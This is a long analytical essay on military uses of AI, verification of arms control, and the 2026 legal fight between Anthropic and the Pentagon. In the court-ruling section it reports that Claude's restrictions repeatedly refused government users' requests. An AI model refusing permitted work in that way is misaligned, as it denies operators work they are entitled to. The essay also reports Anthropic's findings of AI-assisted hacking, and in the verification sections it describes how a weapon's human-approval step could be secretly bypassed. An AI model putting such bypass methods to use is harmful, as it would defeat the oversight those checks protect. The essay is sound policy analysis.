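Another case in Anthropic's account shows that a small change can turn analysis into a plan of attack. A user in China, whom Anthropic linked to military research institutes, used Claude to build software that ranked radars, missile sites and command posts by value and vulnerability and assigned jamming aircraft to them. The program could have passed for a general simulation until the user, partway through the project, changed the default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan.

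### The case for logistics as plain support

Predictive maintenance is probably the least controversial military use of AI. The software uses old repair logs and readings such as engine temperature, airframe stress and weather exposure to predict which part will fail. Wood and colleagues note that civil aviation already uses similar techniques. A wrong prediction can ground a sound aircraft or let a bad part fail in flight, which may kill the crew. But the output does not refer to an enemy, a building or a place to attack. *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, records that participants in a 2019 workshop counted cheaper logistics among the benefits of military AI.

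Supplying ammunition is closer to the fighting. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes using AI to keep American artillery units stocked. Staff now forecast how many shells each unit will need, find out how many it has, draft an order and plan the delivery, much of it by email, chat and spreadsheet. The units' stock reports are reputed to be incomplete and inaccurate. With better data, software could keep a draft order up to date for a commander to approve, and plan the trucks' routes much as FedEx or Amazon does.

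The study suggests building this into Maven because Maven already holds the list of planned targets, from which staff can forecast the demand for shells. The supply software would therefore have access to that list, but it would still be a support use, since it would send trucks to guns and would not choose where the guns fire. Its forecasts could, however, influence the fighting indirectly. If they showed that the most accurate shells would run out in three days, a commander might save them and fire less accurate ones at a target near houses. According to Defense One, the Iran war showed the Pentagon that it needed a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of its munitions.

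Ordinary purchasing can also help a weapons programme. Anthropic found a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau using Claude to look for suppliers and draft requests for quotes that hid the Russian buyers. It said such cases are hard to catch because each request looks mundane. A government that wants to stop this needs sanctions and export controls, which restrict buyers and goods. A line between support uses and weapon uses would not help, because asking the price of a magnetometer is a support use under any definition.

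### When the delivery is a bomb

Planning air strikes is the hard case. The American air tasking cycle takes 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of a day's missions. In that time, staff agree on a list of targets, choose a weapon for each, find aircraft, crews and refuelling tankers, and write the orders. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare one step, assigning aircraft and weapons to missions, to parcel delivery, with bases as the warehouses and targets as the addresses. They think commercial scheduling methods suit this step very well and might cut it from 12–18 hours to a few. They are more cautious about automating the choice of weapon for each target, which they would leave to experienced people.

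Scheduling air strikes is mathematically similar to scheduling parcel deliveries, but the harm a bomb does depends on who is nearby when it lands. Suppose an approved target is an arms store beside a school. The software might schedule the strike for ten in the morning because a tanker is free then, although the school would be empty at ten at night. Or it might assign a large bomb because the base with smaller ones has no spare aircraft. In both cases the software has not chosen the target, but it has affected how many children are likely to die, and perhaps whether the attack is lawful. Planners can prevent this by ruling out school hours or large bombs for that target, provided they know about the school and remember to enter the limit.

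Automation could also prevent some mistakes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe staff at different headquarters keeping their own copies of the target list and the list of places they must not strike. Someone working from an old copy can attack a building that colleagues have already taken off the target list. A single shared system would make that error less likely.

Some armed forces already use AI for these steps. In March 2026, Stanley said that Maven had identified the American unit best placed to strike a given target in Iran and had generated plans that specified the munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. That seems to go beyond what Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco thought AI could do reliably, though it is unclear from Stanley's description how much the planners changed Maven's plans.

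Bloomberg Law's *Israel Quietly Puts AI Systems at Center of Military Operations* (2023) introduces Israel's Fire Factory system as a way to organize "wartime logistics", and says it calculates munition loads, assigns thousands of approved targets to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule. Human operators vet and approve the targets and the raid plans, according to The Japan Times' *Israel quietly embeds AI military systems* (2023). But Tal Mimran, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, told AFCEA, an association for military communications, that Fire Factory sorts information into possible threats and targets before Gospel produces the final list, which would mean it helps select targets. The name may cover several functions, or one of the accounts may be wrong, but "logistics" is clearly not a safe term to use in a rule.

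A more useful test is whether a different output could directly change who gets hurt. Changing a fuel truck's route would rarely do that, but changing the time of a strike or the weapon used easily could. By this test, strike scheduling belongs in the same category as target recommendation, even if the software came from a parcel delivery company.

### When support systems are lawful targets

An army can lawfully attack its enemy's support systems if they meet the two conditions that Article 52 of Additional Protocol I sets for attacking an object. The object must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

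An army headquarters server used to plan ammunition deliveries will usually meet both conditions, while one used to calculate soldiers' pensions probably meets neither. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual interprets the first condition broadly enough to include some objects that sustain a war economically, such as oil exports that pay for it. Many lawyers outside the United States reject that interpretation.

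Commercial data centres are harder to judge. If one runs the army's ammunition planner, it can become a lawful target even though it also stores hospital records. The attacker must count the expected harm to patients in deciding whether an attack is proportionate, and must use a less harmful method, such as cutting the army's connection, if one is feasible. If the army moves its planner elsewhere, the data centre normally regains its protection from attack. Its engineers remain civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting, but their presence does not make the building immune.

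An army that rents computing power to manage its supplies may put the provider's other customers at risk, even if its software is harmless. Civilian users of GPS face the same risk.

### Finding a flaw and using it

A security flaw is a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend. A defender has to find the flaw to fix it, and often has to show that someone could exploit it before the owner will take it seriously. An attacker needs the same knowledge. They differ in whether they tell the owner or break in, and sometimes they do both. Companies pay rewards to people who report flaws, and Anthropic describes an attacker who claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies the attacker had broken into and extorted.

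A rule that allowed models to find flaws only for defence would therefore have to depend on facts about the user. Anthropic took this approach in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it kept from general release because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organizations access to the model to secure their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

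This finding partly supports the restriction, because exploiting flaws is the more dangerous part of the work. It also suggests that the benefit is temporary. If Mythos was seven months ahead, other developers might catch up in about that time, so the restriction mainly gave defenders several months to repair their software.

In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public. Its safeguards send some requests to a weaker model, so Anthropic was now restricting use by request as well as by customer. By September, Anthropic had found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. That is encouraging, but the company can report only the misuse it detects, and the attackers it caught had been quite effective with its less capable models.

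Most attackers do not seem to need the best model. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the ones it had seen. Restricting a model's release can delay the spread of an ability that only one or two models have, but it has little effect on attacks that a free model can already carry out.

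### When a cyber operation becomes an attack

The law of war defines an attack more narrowly than everyday speech, which calls any break-in to a computer a cyberattack. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", and the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations, applies this to operations reasonably expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. Under this definition, an operation that makes a generator tear itself apart is an attack, unlike one that copies the power company's emails.

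Espionage generally falls below the threshold even when it serves a war. Anthropic reported that a Russian-speaking group, apparently working for the Russian state, used Claude in operations against more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the software kit for a drone's vision system. These thefts may help Russia defeat Ukrainian drones, but the law treats them as spying because stealing a design does not damage anything.

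The disputed cases are operations that go beyond spying but cause no physical damage. If an army shuts down a railway's signalling computers for a week without breaking them, the ICRC would call it an attack because the computers no longer work. Some governments would call it an attack only if it caused physical damage. The classification matters because the rules of distinction and proportionality apply most fully to attacks. Governments must also decide whether an operation is serious enough to be a use of force under the UN Charter. They have been slow to apply that term to interference that breaks nothing, such as satellite jamming.

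An AI system that looks for flaws is a support use, while one that carries out the attack on the generator is a weapon use, because it is part of what applies the force. In the operations that Anthropic described, people still set the targets and reviewed what their agents stole. A military operation of that kind would resemble a semi-autonomous weapon. But if an officer told an agent to disable an enemy's railways and left it to decide which computers to shut down, the agent would select and engage its own targets.

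People who would restrict only weapons that act without a human have not really addressed AI agents that carry out cyber operations on their own. Amodei accepts cyber operations without distinguishing spying from sabotage, and Directive 3000.09 does not cover them. Yet one objection to autonomous weapons, that their users cannot foresee what the weapons will strike, applies at least as well to an agent acting on its own in a network that soldiers share with hospitals. CBS News reported that an internal Pentagon memo hinted that the military was using Anthropic's AI in cyber warfare, so such agents may soon be in use.

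### How the three views class each use

The table gives the position that follows from each view. The entries for cyber operations are partly inferred, because supporters of all three views have written much less about them than about bombs and drones.

| Use | Existing law is enough | Restrict weapons that act without a human | Also restrict help with targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis | Allowed | Support use, no new limit | Support use until the software proposes targets |
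| Logistics | Allowed | Support use, no new limit | Support use for repairs and supplies; restricted for strike scheduling |
| Target recommendation | Allowed, but officers must verify each target | Support use if a person really chooses | Restricted by a ban or by special duties |
| Cyber operations | Allowed, but attacks must follow the law of war | Mostly no new limit; unclear for agents that choose what to disable | Restricted where software proposes what to attack |
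| Autonomous engagement | Allowed if each attack is lawful | Weapon use, banned or regulated | Weapon use, banned or regulated |

Under all three views, militaries may use AI for repairs, supplies and most intelligence analysis. Only people who reject military AI altogether, like Acheson, would stop an air force from using it to predict engine failures. All three views also hold that the law of war governs any attack, whatever software helped to plan it. They differ most over AI that recommends targets.

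The class of some systems depends on how they are used. A program that counts missile launchers is an intelligence tool when a treaty office uses it. It becomes a targeting tool when it sends coordinates to an air force with a recommendation to strike, and part of an autonomous weapon if it is connected to a missile that fires without human approval. Similarly, a scheduling program is a logistics tool when it plans fuel deliveries, but it helps with targeting when it sets the time of a raid.

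Wood and colleagues argue that people debating military AI should name the system they mean instead of talking about "AI" in general. They compare two products for intelligence work. Clearview AI, which matches faces against billions of images from the internet, has offered its service to Ukraine. Its likely errors include mistaking one person for another, perhaps more often in some ethnic groups. Primer sells software that picks Russian speech out of intercepted audio, then translates and summarizes it. This software is more likely to misread a harmless local expression as a threat. Testing the face-matching tool for ethnic bias would reveal almost nothing about how well the audio tool understands a regional dialect.

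Wood and colleagues' argument is correct but incomplete, because a system by itself rarely shows whether its use is permissible. They accept this, and set context aside for reasons of length. Maven, for example, is one system, but it already belongs in at least three rows of the table. A workable rule would have to specify the task, who receives the output and what they can do with it next. The rule would be long, and armies would have to review it whenever they connected a program to something new. But it would let them approve Maven for the budget office with little scrutiny and examine it much more closely before it set the time of an air raid.

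## Can states check each other's military AI?

A rule detailed enough to separate using Maven for budgets from using it for air raids would depend on facts that only the army using Maven can see. That may be acceptable when a government regulates its own forces. It is a much bigger problem between rivals, because a government that gives up a useful weapon wants verification, a way to check that its enemy has given it up too.

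### What makes a limit checkable

In 2023, political scientists compared 24 weapons technologies, from early firearms to drones, and found two properties that help to explain which ones states managed to limit. One is how easily an outsider can tell military and civilian versions apart. Battleships had heavy guns and thick armour that no cargo ship carried, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 could limit them without inspections.

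The other property is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which affects what inspectors might learn by accident. A visit to a uranium plant reveals little about a country's tanks or car industry, but a visit to a drone factory could reveal weak points in the army's other drones and the manufacturer's trade secrets. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, quote Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the openness that proves one side is complying may also show the other side how to defeat it.

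The prospects for arms control are worst when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it is in use almost everywhere. The researchers put cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since about 1970, motor vehicles and modern biotechnology in this group. The only agreement they found covering any of these was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. They expect AI to join the group, and suggest that states regulate what armed forces do with AI rather than what AI they possess.

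A technology can become easier to check, as long-range rockets did. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States also asked for inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in underground silos while the larger space rockets still flew from well-known pads. American officials stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

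This theory explains rockets persuasively but is less certain as a forecast. The researchers scored the technologies themselves, and some of their groups contain only a few cases. They also left out technologies that only support armed forces, such as communications equipment. They knew of no international agreements limiting these and thought states had little to gain from any. A treaty on targeting software would therefore have very little precedent.

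### Uranium, chemicals and satellites

Nuclear safeguards work because inspectors can measure the material. The same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspecting the machines reveals little about their purpose. But most power reactors use uranium with less than 5% of the isotope U-235, while a weapon typically needs about 90%. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) weigh the uranium, take samples, seal containers and compare the totals with the operator's records. They can only do this at sites they know about. Before 1991, Iraq worked secretly on a bomb while inspectors checked the material it had declared.

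The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a closer model for AI because it bans chemicals partly by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ink and mustard gas, so an army depot with several tonnes of it would have much more to explain than an ink factory with a few drums.

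Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare certain chemicals and facilities, and international inspectors visit the facilities. Chemical companies wanted to protect their trade secrets, so the rules let a site restrict what inspectors see, for example by covering equipment. The system has gaps. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it had declared, but investigators later used evidence left by the gas to conclude that its air force had dropped chlorine on Syrian towns.

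Quantity is the most useful clue for checking compliance with the convention, but it would not help with a purpose-based ban on AI. A hospital and an artillery headquarters might each run one copy of the same language model, and neither would need a suspicious amount of anything.

Space is the least encouraging of the three comparisons. The Russian-Chinese draft treaty of 2008 had no verification system and left verification to a possible later protocol. The United States objected that nobody could effectively verify a ban on weapons in orbit. Verification had also been a problem in the Soviet-American talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, which could approach other spacecraft. The Americans said they would not use it as a weapon but could not work out how to prove this.

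The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a complete ban on anti-satellite weapons was unverifiable because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. It added that inspections might reveal military secrets. Repair satellites still make such a ban hard to verify, because radar can track them but cannot show what their operators intend. The United States also had military reasons to reject a ban, so solving the verification problem might not have produced a treaty.

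| Technology | How an outsider can identify a violation | What inspections might reveal | Checks on states so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | By measuring it | Little about other forces | Routine inspections |
| Toxic chemicals | By type, quantity and setting | Trade secrets | Declarations and inspections with limited access |
| Satellites | Often only by what they do | Intelligence and communications secrets | Mostly tracking and national intelligence |
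| Military AI | Rarely from outside | Targets, tactics and weaknesses | No agreed inspection system |

### What an inspector would find inside a weapon

Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range nuclear missiles, inspectors used a detector that told missile types apart by the neutrons they emitted, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Nothing comparable exists for AI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that an inspector in a data centre would find no physical trace that separates permitted computing from prohibited computing. Similarly, Lamberth and Scharre note that a weapon that chooses its own targets can look exactly like one that does not.

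The inspector would therefore need to see the software. Part of it may be a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers adjusted during training. Researchers are learning to interpret such networks, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* judges that their methods cannot yet produce evidence that experts would universally accept. An inspector could read every number in a munition's image-recognition network and still not know how the munition would respond to a school bus.

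A requirement for human approval is easier to check because it need not be part of the network. It may be a few lines of ordinary code that block the attack until an operator sends a command. The inspector could read those lines, then check that the program in the munition has the same digital fingerprint as the approved one. But the inspector would also have to rule out a hidden command that skips the approval step, or a second chip that ignores it. That means searching the whole weapon, and the state that owns it would worry that the inspector was learning how to jam it.

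Even a perfect inspection would soon be out of date. Suppose inspectors confirm that none of an army's 500 munitions can attack without an operator's approval. If ten technicians each need two minutes to update a munition, they can remove the approval step from all 500 in 100 minutes. By contrast, the IAEA aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within about a month, a goal based partly on how long a state would need to make a weapon from it.

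Crews can switch some weapons, such as the Patriot, from manual to automatic firing without a software update. An inspector who saw a Patriot in manual mode would learn only how the crew was operating it that day. A ban on all systems that can fire automatically would be easier to check, but it would also prohibit a useful defence against missiles.

Lamberth and Scharre conclude that inspections will remain a "weak option" unless states can deal with quick software updates. One remedy is to attach a device that reports every software change, but they warn that a routine improvement reported just before a war might look like preparation to break the agreement.

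### Logs, tests and hardware limits

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for keeping military AI within the law, warns that investigators may be unable to establish who authorised an attack, under which orders and on what data. Good logs would help by showing who approved the attack, when, and which version of the software was running. They are less useful to a rival because the army being checked keeps them. Cryptography can make it hard to alter an entry secretly, but it cannot prove that the army recorded every attack. A complete log would also reveal a great deal to an enemy about how the army chooses targets.

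Inspectors who observe a test can see for themselves that a drone circles a mock target and does not attack until someone approves, but they see only the mode its owner has chosen to demonstrate. Tests are better suited to rules on behaviour that other countries can keep observing afterwards. For example, Lamberth and Scharre suggest rules for how autonomous naval vessels should act near other ships. A foreign crew could see a violation without knowing the vessel's code, although an update could still change its behaviour without warning.

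States could also build the limit into hardware. A manufacturer could put the approval step in memory that nobody can rewrite, so that an army would have to replace a part to remove it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes tamper-resistant devices attached to AI chips. In a drone, such a device might prove to another country what limits the software contains. The paper calls this use speculative, and calls preventing an army from swapping out the chip in a conflict "a very difficult problem". A companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), adds that a state could stop the checks and break its promise at any time. According to that paper, the arrangement could still be stable if both sides want it and each can respond in kind.

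This limitation is not fatal, since states can leave most arms agreements. A device that made cheating take three weeks of work in a guarded depot would give the other side some time to notice. A device would not help much if soldiers could replace the chip in the field.

Lamberth and Scharre suggest a cruder approach. Governments that fear swarms of small drones hunting people could ban all small armed drones, whatever software the drones carry. Cold War treaties similarly banned or limited whole classes of missiles, including some that could carry conventional warheads, because nobody could easily see which warhead was inside. Armies would give up much more under a drone ban, since it would include drones that a person steers all the way to the target. Armies that rely on such drones every day, as Ukraine's does, would be very unlikely to agree.

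### What computing records can show

Other proposals involve monitoring the computers that train and run AI models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this. Chips could keep protected records of their own work. Devices could record the data passing between chips, or sensors could measure the chips' power use and compare it with what the owner had declared. The other three methods rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying.

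Together, these methods might show whether a declared data centre did the work its owner reported, and whether there is another data centre that the owner did not report. The IAEA faces similar questions about uranium. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify rules this way, including some military limits, but they say that many of the technologies do not yet exist or have not been seriously tested. States could probably get around the chip-based and device-based checks until the technology improves substantially. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

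The larger limitation for military AI is scale. Baker and colleagues consider projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Training a leading language model takes about that much computing power, but the image-recognition program in an anti-tank missile takes far too little to be caught. Running a finished model also takes much less computing power than training it, and anyone who has a copy can use it. Monitoring could therefore detect that a country had trained a powerful model but miss an army using a smaller or older one to select targets.

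Hardware could also restrict where a model runs. The flexible-guarantees proposal would let a state prove that its civilian models ran only in known civilian data centres. This would help guard against secret military deployment, but many armed forces use commercial models openly. In those cases, the difficulty is knowing whether an officer has asked a model for a summary or for a target.

To check whether a model helped an officer with targeting, an inspector would need to see the officer's questions and the model's answers, which could amount to the army's target list. A rule against such help is therefore even harder to verify than a rule on autonomous weapons, where the inspector at least has a physical object to examine. If Central Command could not tell Airwars whether Maven had assisted a particular strike, a foreign inspector would have little chance of finding out.

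Inspectors could visit the factories instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inspections of military production sites as highly feasible within two to four years, though it predicts that a lack of political will and the loss of privacy will be major barriers. These inspections would look for exceptionally powerful new weapons, such as weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors might find a new kind of missile, but they would be much less likely to notice that an approval step had been removed from an existing one.

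### What Washington and Beijing have promised

The United States and China have made several statements about human control of military AI, but neither has published a way to check them. Their firmest commitment concerns nuclear weapons. In September 2024, China did not sign a Seoul summit declaration calling for human control over nuclear weapons (Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons*, 2024). Two months later in Lima, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made that statement before (White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

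The wording took about a year of "grinding diplomacy", according to *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), an article from the American think tank CNAS. It would still allow software to assess the warning of an attack, recommend a response and prepare the orders, as long as a person kept the final decision. Lamberth and Scharre think a rival probably could not observe AI's role in nuclear command at all, which makes this promise, the most important the two countries have made, among the hardest to check.

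In 2026 the United States and China declined to join the declaration at the A Coruña summit on responsible military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. But in May, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI (CISS, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, 2026). During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). In its account of the talks, China also said that AI should remain "always under human control" (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

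The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI) (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In the same interview, he described the agreement as covering "major" military actions and operations. An agreement on any military decision could rule out a naval gun that fires on missiles by itself, but if only major operations are covered, a general could order an offensive and let autonomous drones choose every target.

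Being "involved" is also a weaker condition than being in control, since an officer who spends twenty seconds approving a target is involved but may not control the decision. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work in practice, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Despite the agreement, Trump also opposed international regulation. In October, a week after the Washington summit, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In Shenzhen, he opposed global AI rules while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). For now, the incident channel may be more useful than the broader promises. If an American drone fired on a Chinese ship by mistake,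 American officials could use the channel to explain what had happened, though China would still have to decide whether to believe them.

### Can a rule work without inspections?

States have followed some arms control rules without inspections. A 1995 protocol bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, and belongs to the same convention under which governments are discussing autonomous weapons. The protocol defines the banned weapons by intended use and sets no limit on their power. Lamberth and Scharre call the protocol successful so far. They also note that the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions have no formal inspections, and that the superpowers held back from deploying neutron bombs without any formal agreement.

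Reciprocity explains much of this restraint. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that armies mostly obeyed the laws of war when their enemies did. A violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. On this evidence, a treaty without inspectors can still work if it makes clear what each side should expect and each fears the other's response to a violation.

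But reciprocity requires each side to notice what the other does. Doctors can examine a blinded soldier, and there is little doubt about what a mine was after it explodes under a truck. Survivors of a drone strike, however, usually cannot tell whether a human operator chose the target. An army could therefore spend months breaking a rule that requires human approval without provoking a response, or face retaliation for a violation it had not committed.

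Accidents make this worse because they can look deliberate. Britain and Germany initially avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940, German bombers went off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint collapsed. A drone that lost its radio link and struck the wrong vehicle could have a similar effect today, because the enemy might assume the drone's owner had deliberately removed the approval step.

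Military value matters too. Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control works best for weapons that are not especially useful. Blinding lasers fit that description, but the armies buying AI targeting consider it useful. Nuclear launch may be an exception, since leaders have strong reasons of their own to keep that decision themselves. The Lima pledge could therefore last without inspections, although it would be hard to show that the pledge itself restrained them.

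Unverifiable rules seem most promising where a breach has visible effects or where each side would gain little by cheating. Breaking the pledge against destructive anti-satellite missile tests, for example, leaves visible debris. Breaches of a ban on weapons that target people might be partly visible, if investigators recovered enough of the weapons and found software that searched for human shapes. A rule on how carefully officers review AI recommendations meets neither condition, because hurried reviews save time and leave no trace on the battlefield.

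### A trial between allies

Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for experts to try to defeat the proposed checks. Two allies could do both with a real weapon at modest cost. Britain and Norway held a comparable exercise for nuclear disarmament in 2009. Norway played a nuclear-armed state, and British inspectors tried to confirm that it had dismantled a mock warhead, without learning how to build one.

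Two allies could run an exercise to test whether inspections work on military AI. One would supply forty loitering munitions and secretly alter ten so that they could attack without approval. Some would have a hidden command, some a replacement chip, and some an update that the owner would install after the inspectors left. Inspectors from the other country would try to find the ten, and a separate team would record everything the inspectors learned about the munition's sensors, range and weaknesses.

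The trial would produce two results that the present debate lacks: how many violations inspectors catch, and how much secret information the owner must reveal for each catch. It should also count false alarms, because an inspector could find all ten altered munitions by flagging all forty. A good result would not prove that inspections would work between rivals, who would allow less access and try harder to cheat. But if friendly inspectors with the full source code missed most of the altered munitions, there would be little point in proposing the same inspections to China or Russia.

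## Can AI companies hold the line by contract?

The company that makes a model has some advantages over a foreign inspector. It knows how the model works, may control the computers that run it, and can refuse to sell to an army that rejects its terms. Several AI companies have used this position to limit military use of their models. But these limits last only as long as the company wants to keep them and the customer accepts them.

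### How the companies' limits changed

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, which then analysed drone video. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles. It promised not to build weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", but said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. The pledge roughly separated support uses from weapon uses, but it was unclear about cases in between, including Maven itself, which found vehicles but did not attack them. Google dropped the pledge in February 2025, citing global competition over AI.

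OpenAI started with a broader rule, banning "military and warfare" use of its models until January 2024, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). It then deleted those words but kept a ban on using its models to develop or use weapons. The weapons limit in its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon covers only autonomous weapons. In about two years, the basis of OpenAI's rule changed from who the customer was, to what the model did, to whether a human was in control.

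In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes for work ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". The Pentagon could brief them on its missions, and they would tell it about their newest models and forecast the dangers of their own products. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called this self-reporting a conflict of interest.

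All four contracts mention refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that such close cooperation casts some doubt on the companies' stated limits. Her doubt is reasonable, but the phrase does not prove that any company agreed to supply AI for autonomous weapons. An autonomous system can be an unarmed supply truck, and Anthropic signed its contract while its usage policy still banned autonomous warfare.

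### Anthropic's two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on looser terms than ordinary customers. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. While these limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

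In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, and asked Anthropic to replace all its limits with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the same two. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. It objected to surveillance because it thought the law had fallen behind the technology. Amodei explained that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

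The Pentagon's main objection was that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. A commander could hardly wait for an answer in the middle of an operation. Michael was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, which press reports identified as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

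On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei called the threats contradictory, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

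Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic received a narrower formal letter on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read it as covering only the use of Claude in Pentagon work, so contractors would still be able to use Claude elsewhere. The same morning, Michael had sent Amodei new contract language and written, "I think we are very close here."

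### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. The older law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise "subvert" them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use or deny it to the government.

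The California court ruled for Anthropic under the older law on 27 August and set the designation aside. It found that the designation broke the statute, denied Anthropic a fair process and punished the company for its speech. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war, but the evidence showed that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. New versions arrive as separate models, which the Pentagon tests before use. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

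A federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result under the 2018 law on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The majority accepted that the company's motives were good but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The lack of a remote off switch did not reassure the majority, because the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude and Anthropic decides how to train them.

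The point about new versions is sound, even though the California court found that an installed model cannot change. Testing might also miss a restriction that appears only in rare situations. The evidence of past refusals is weaker, because the refusals described in the California ruling came from a commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

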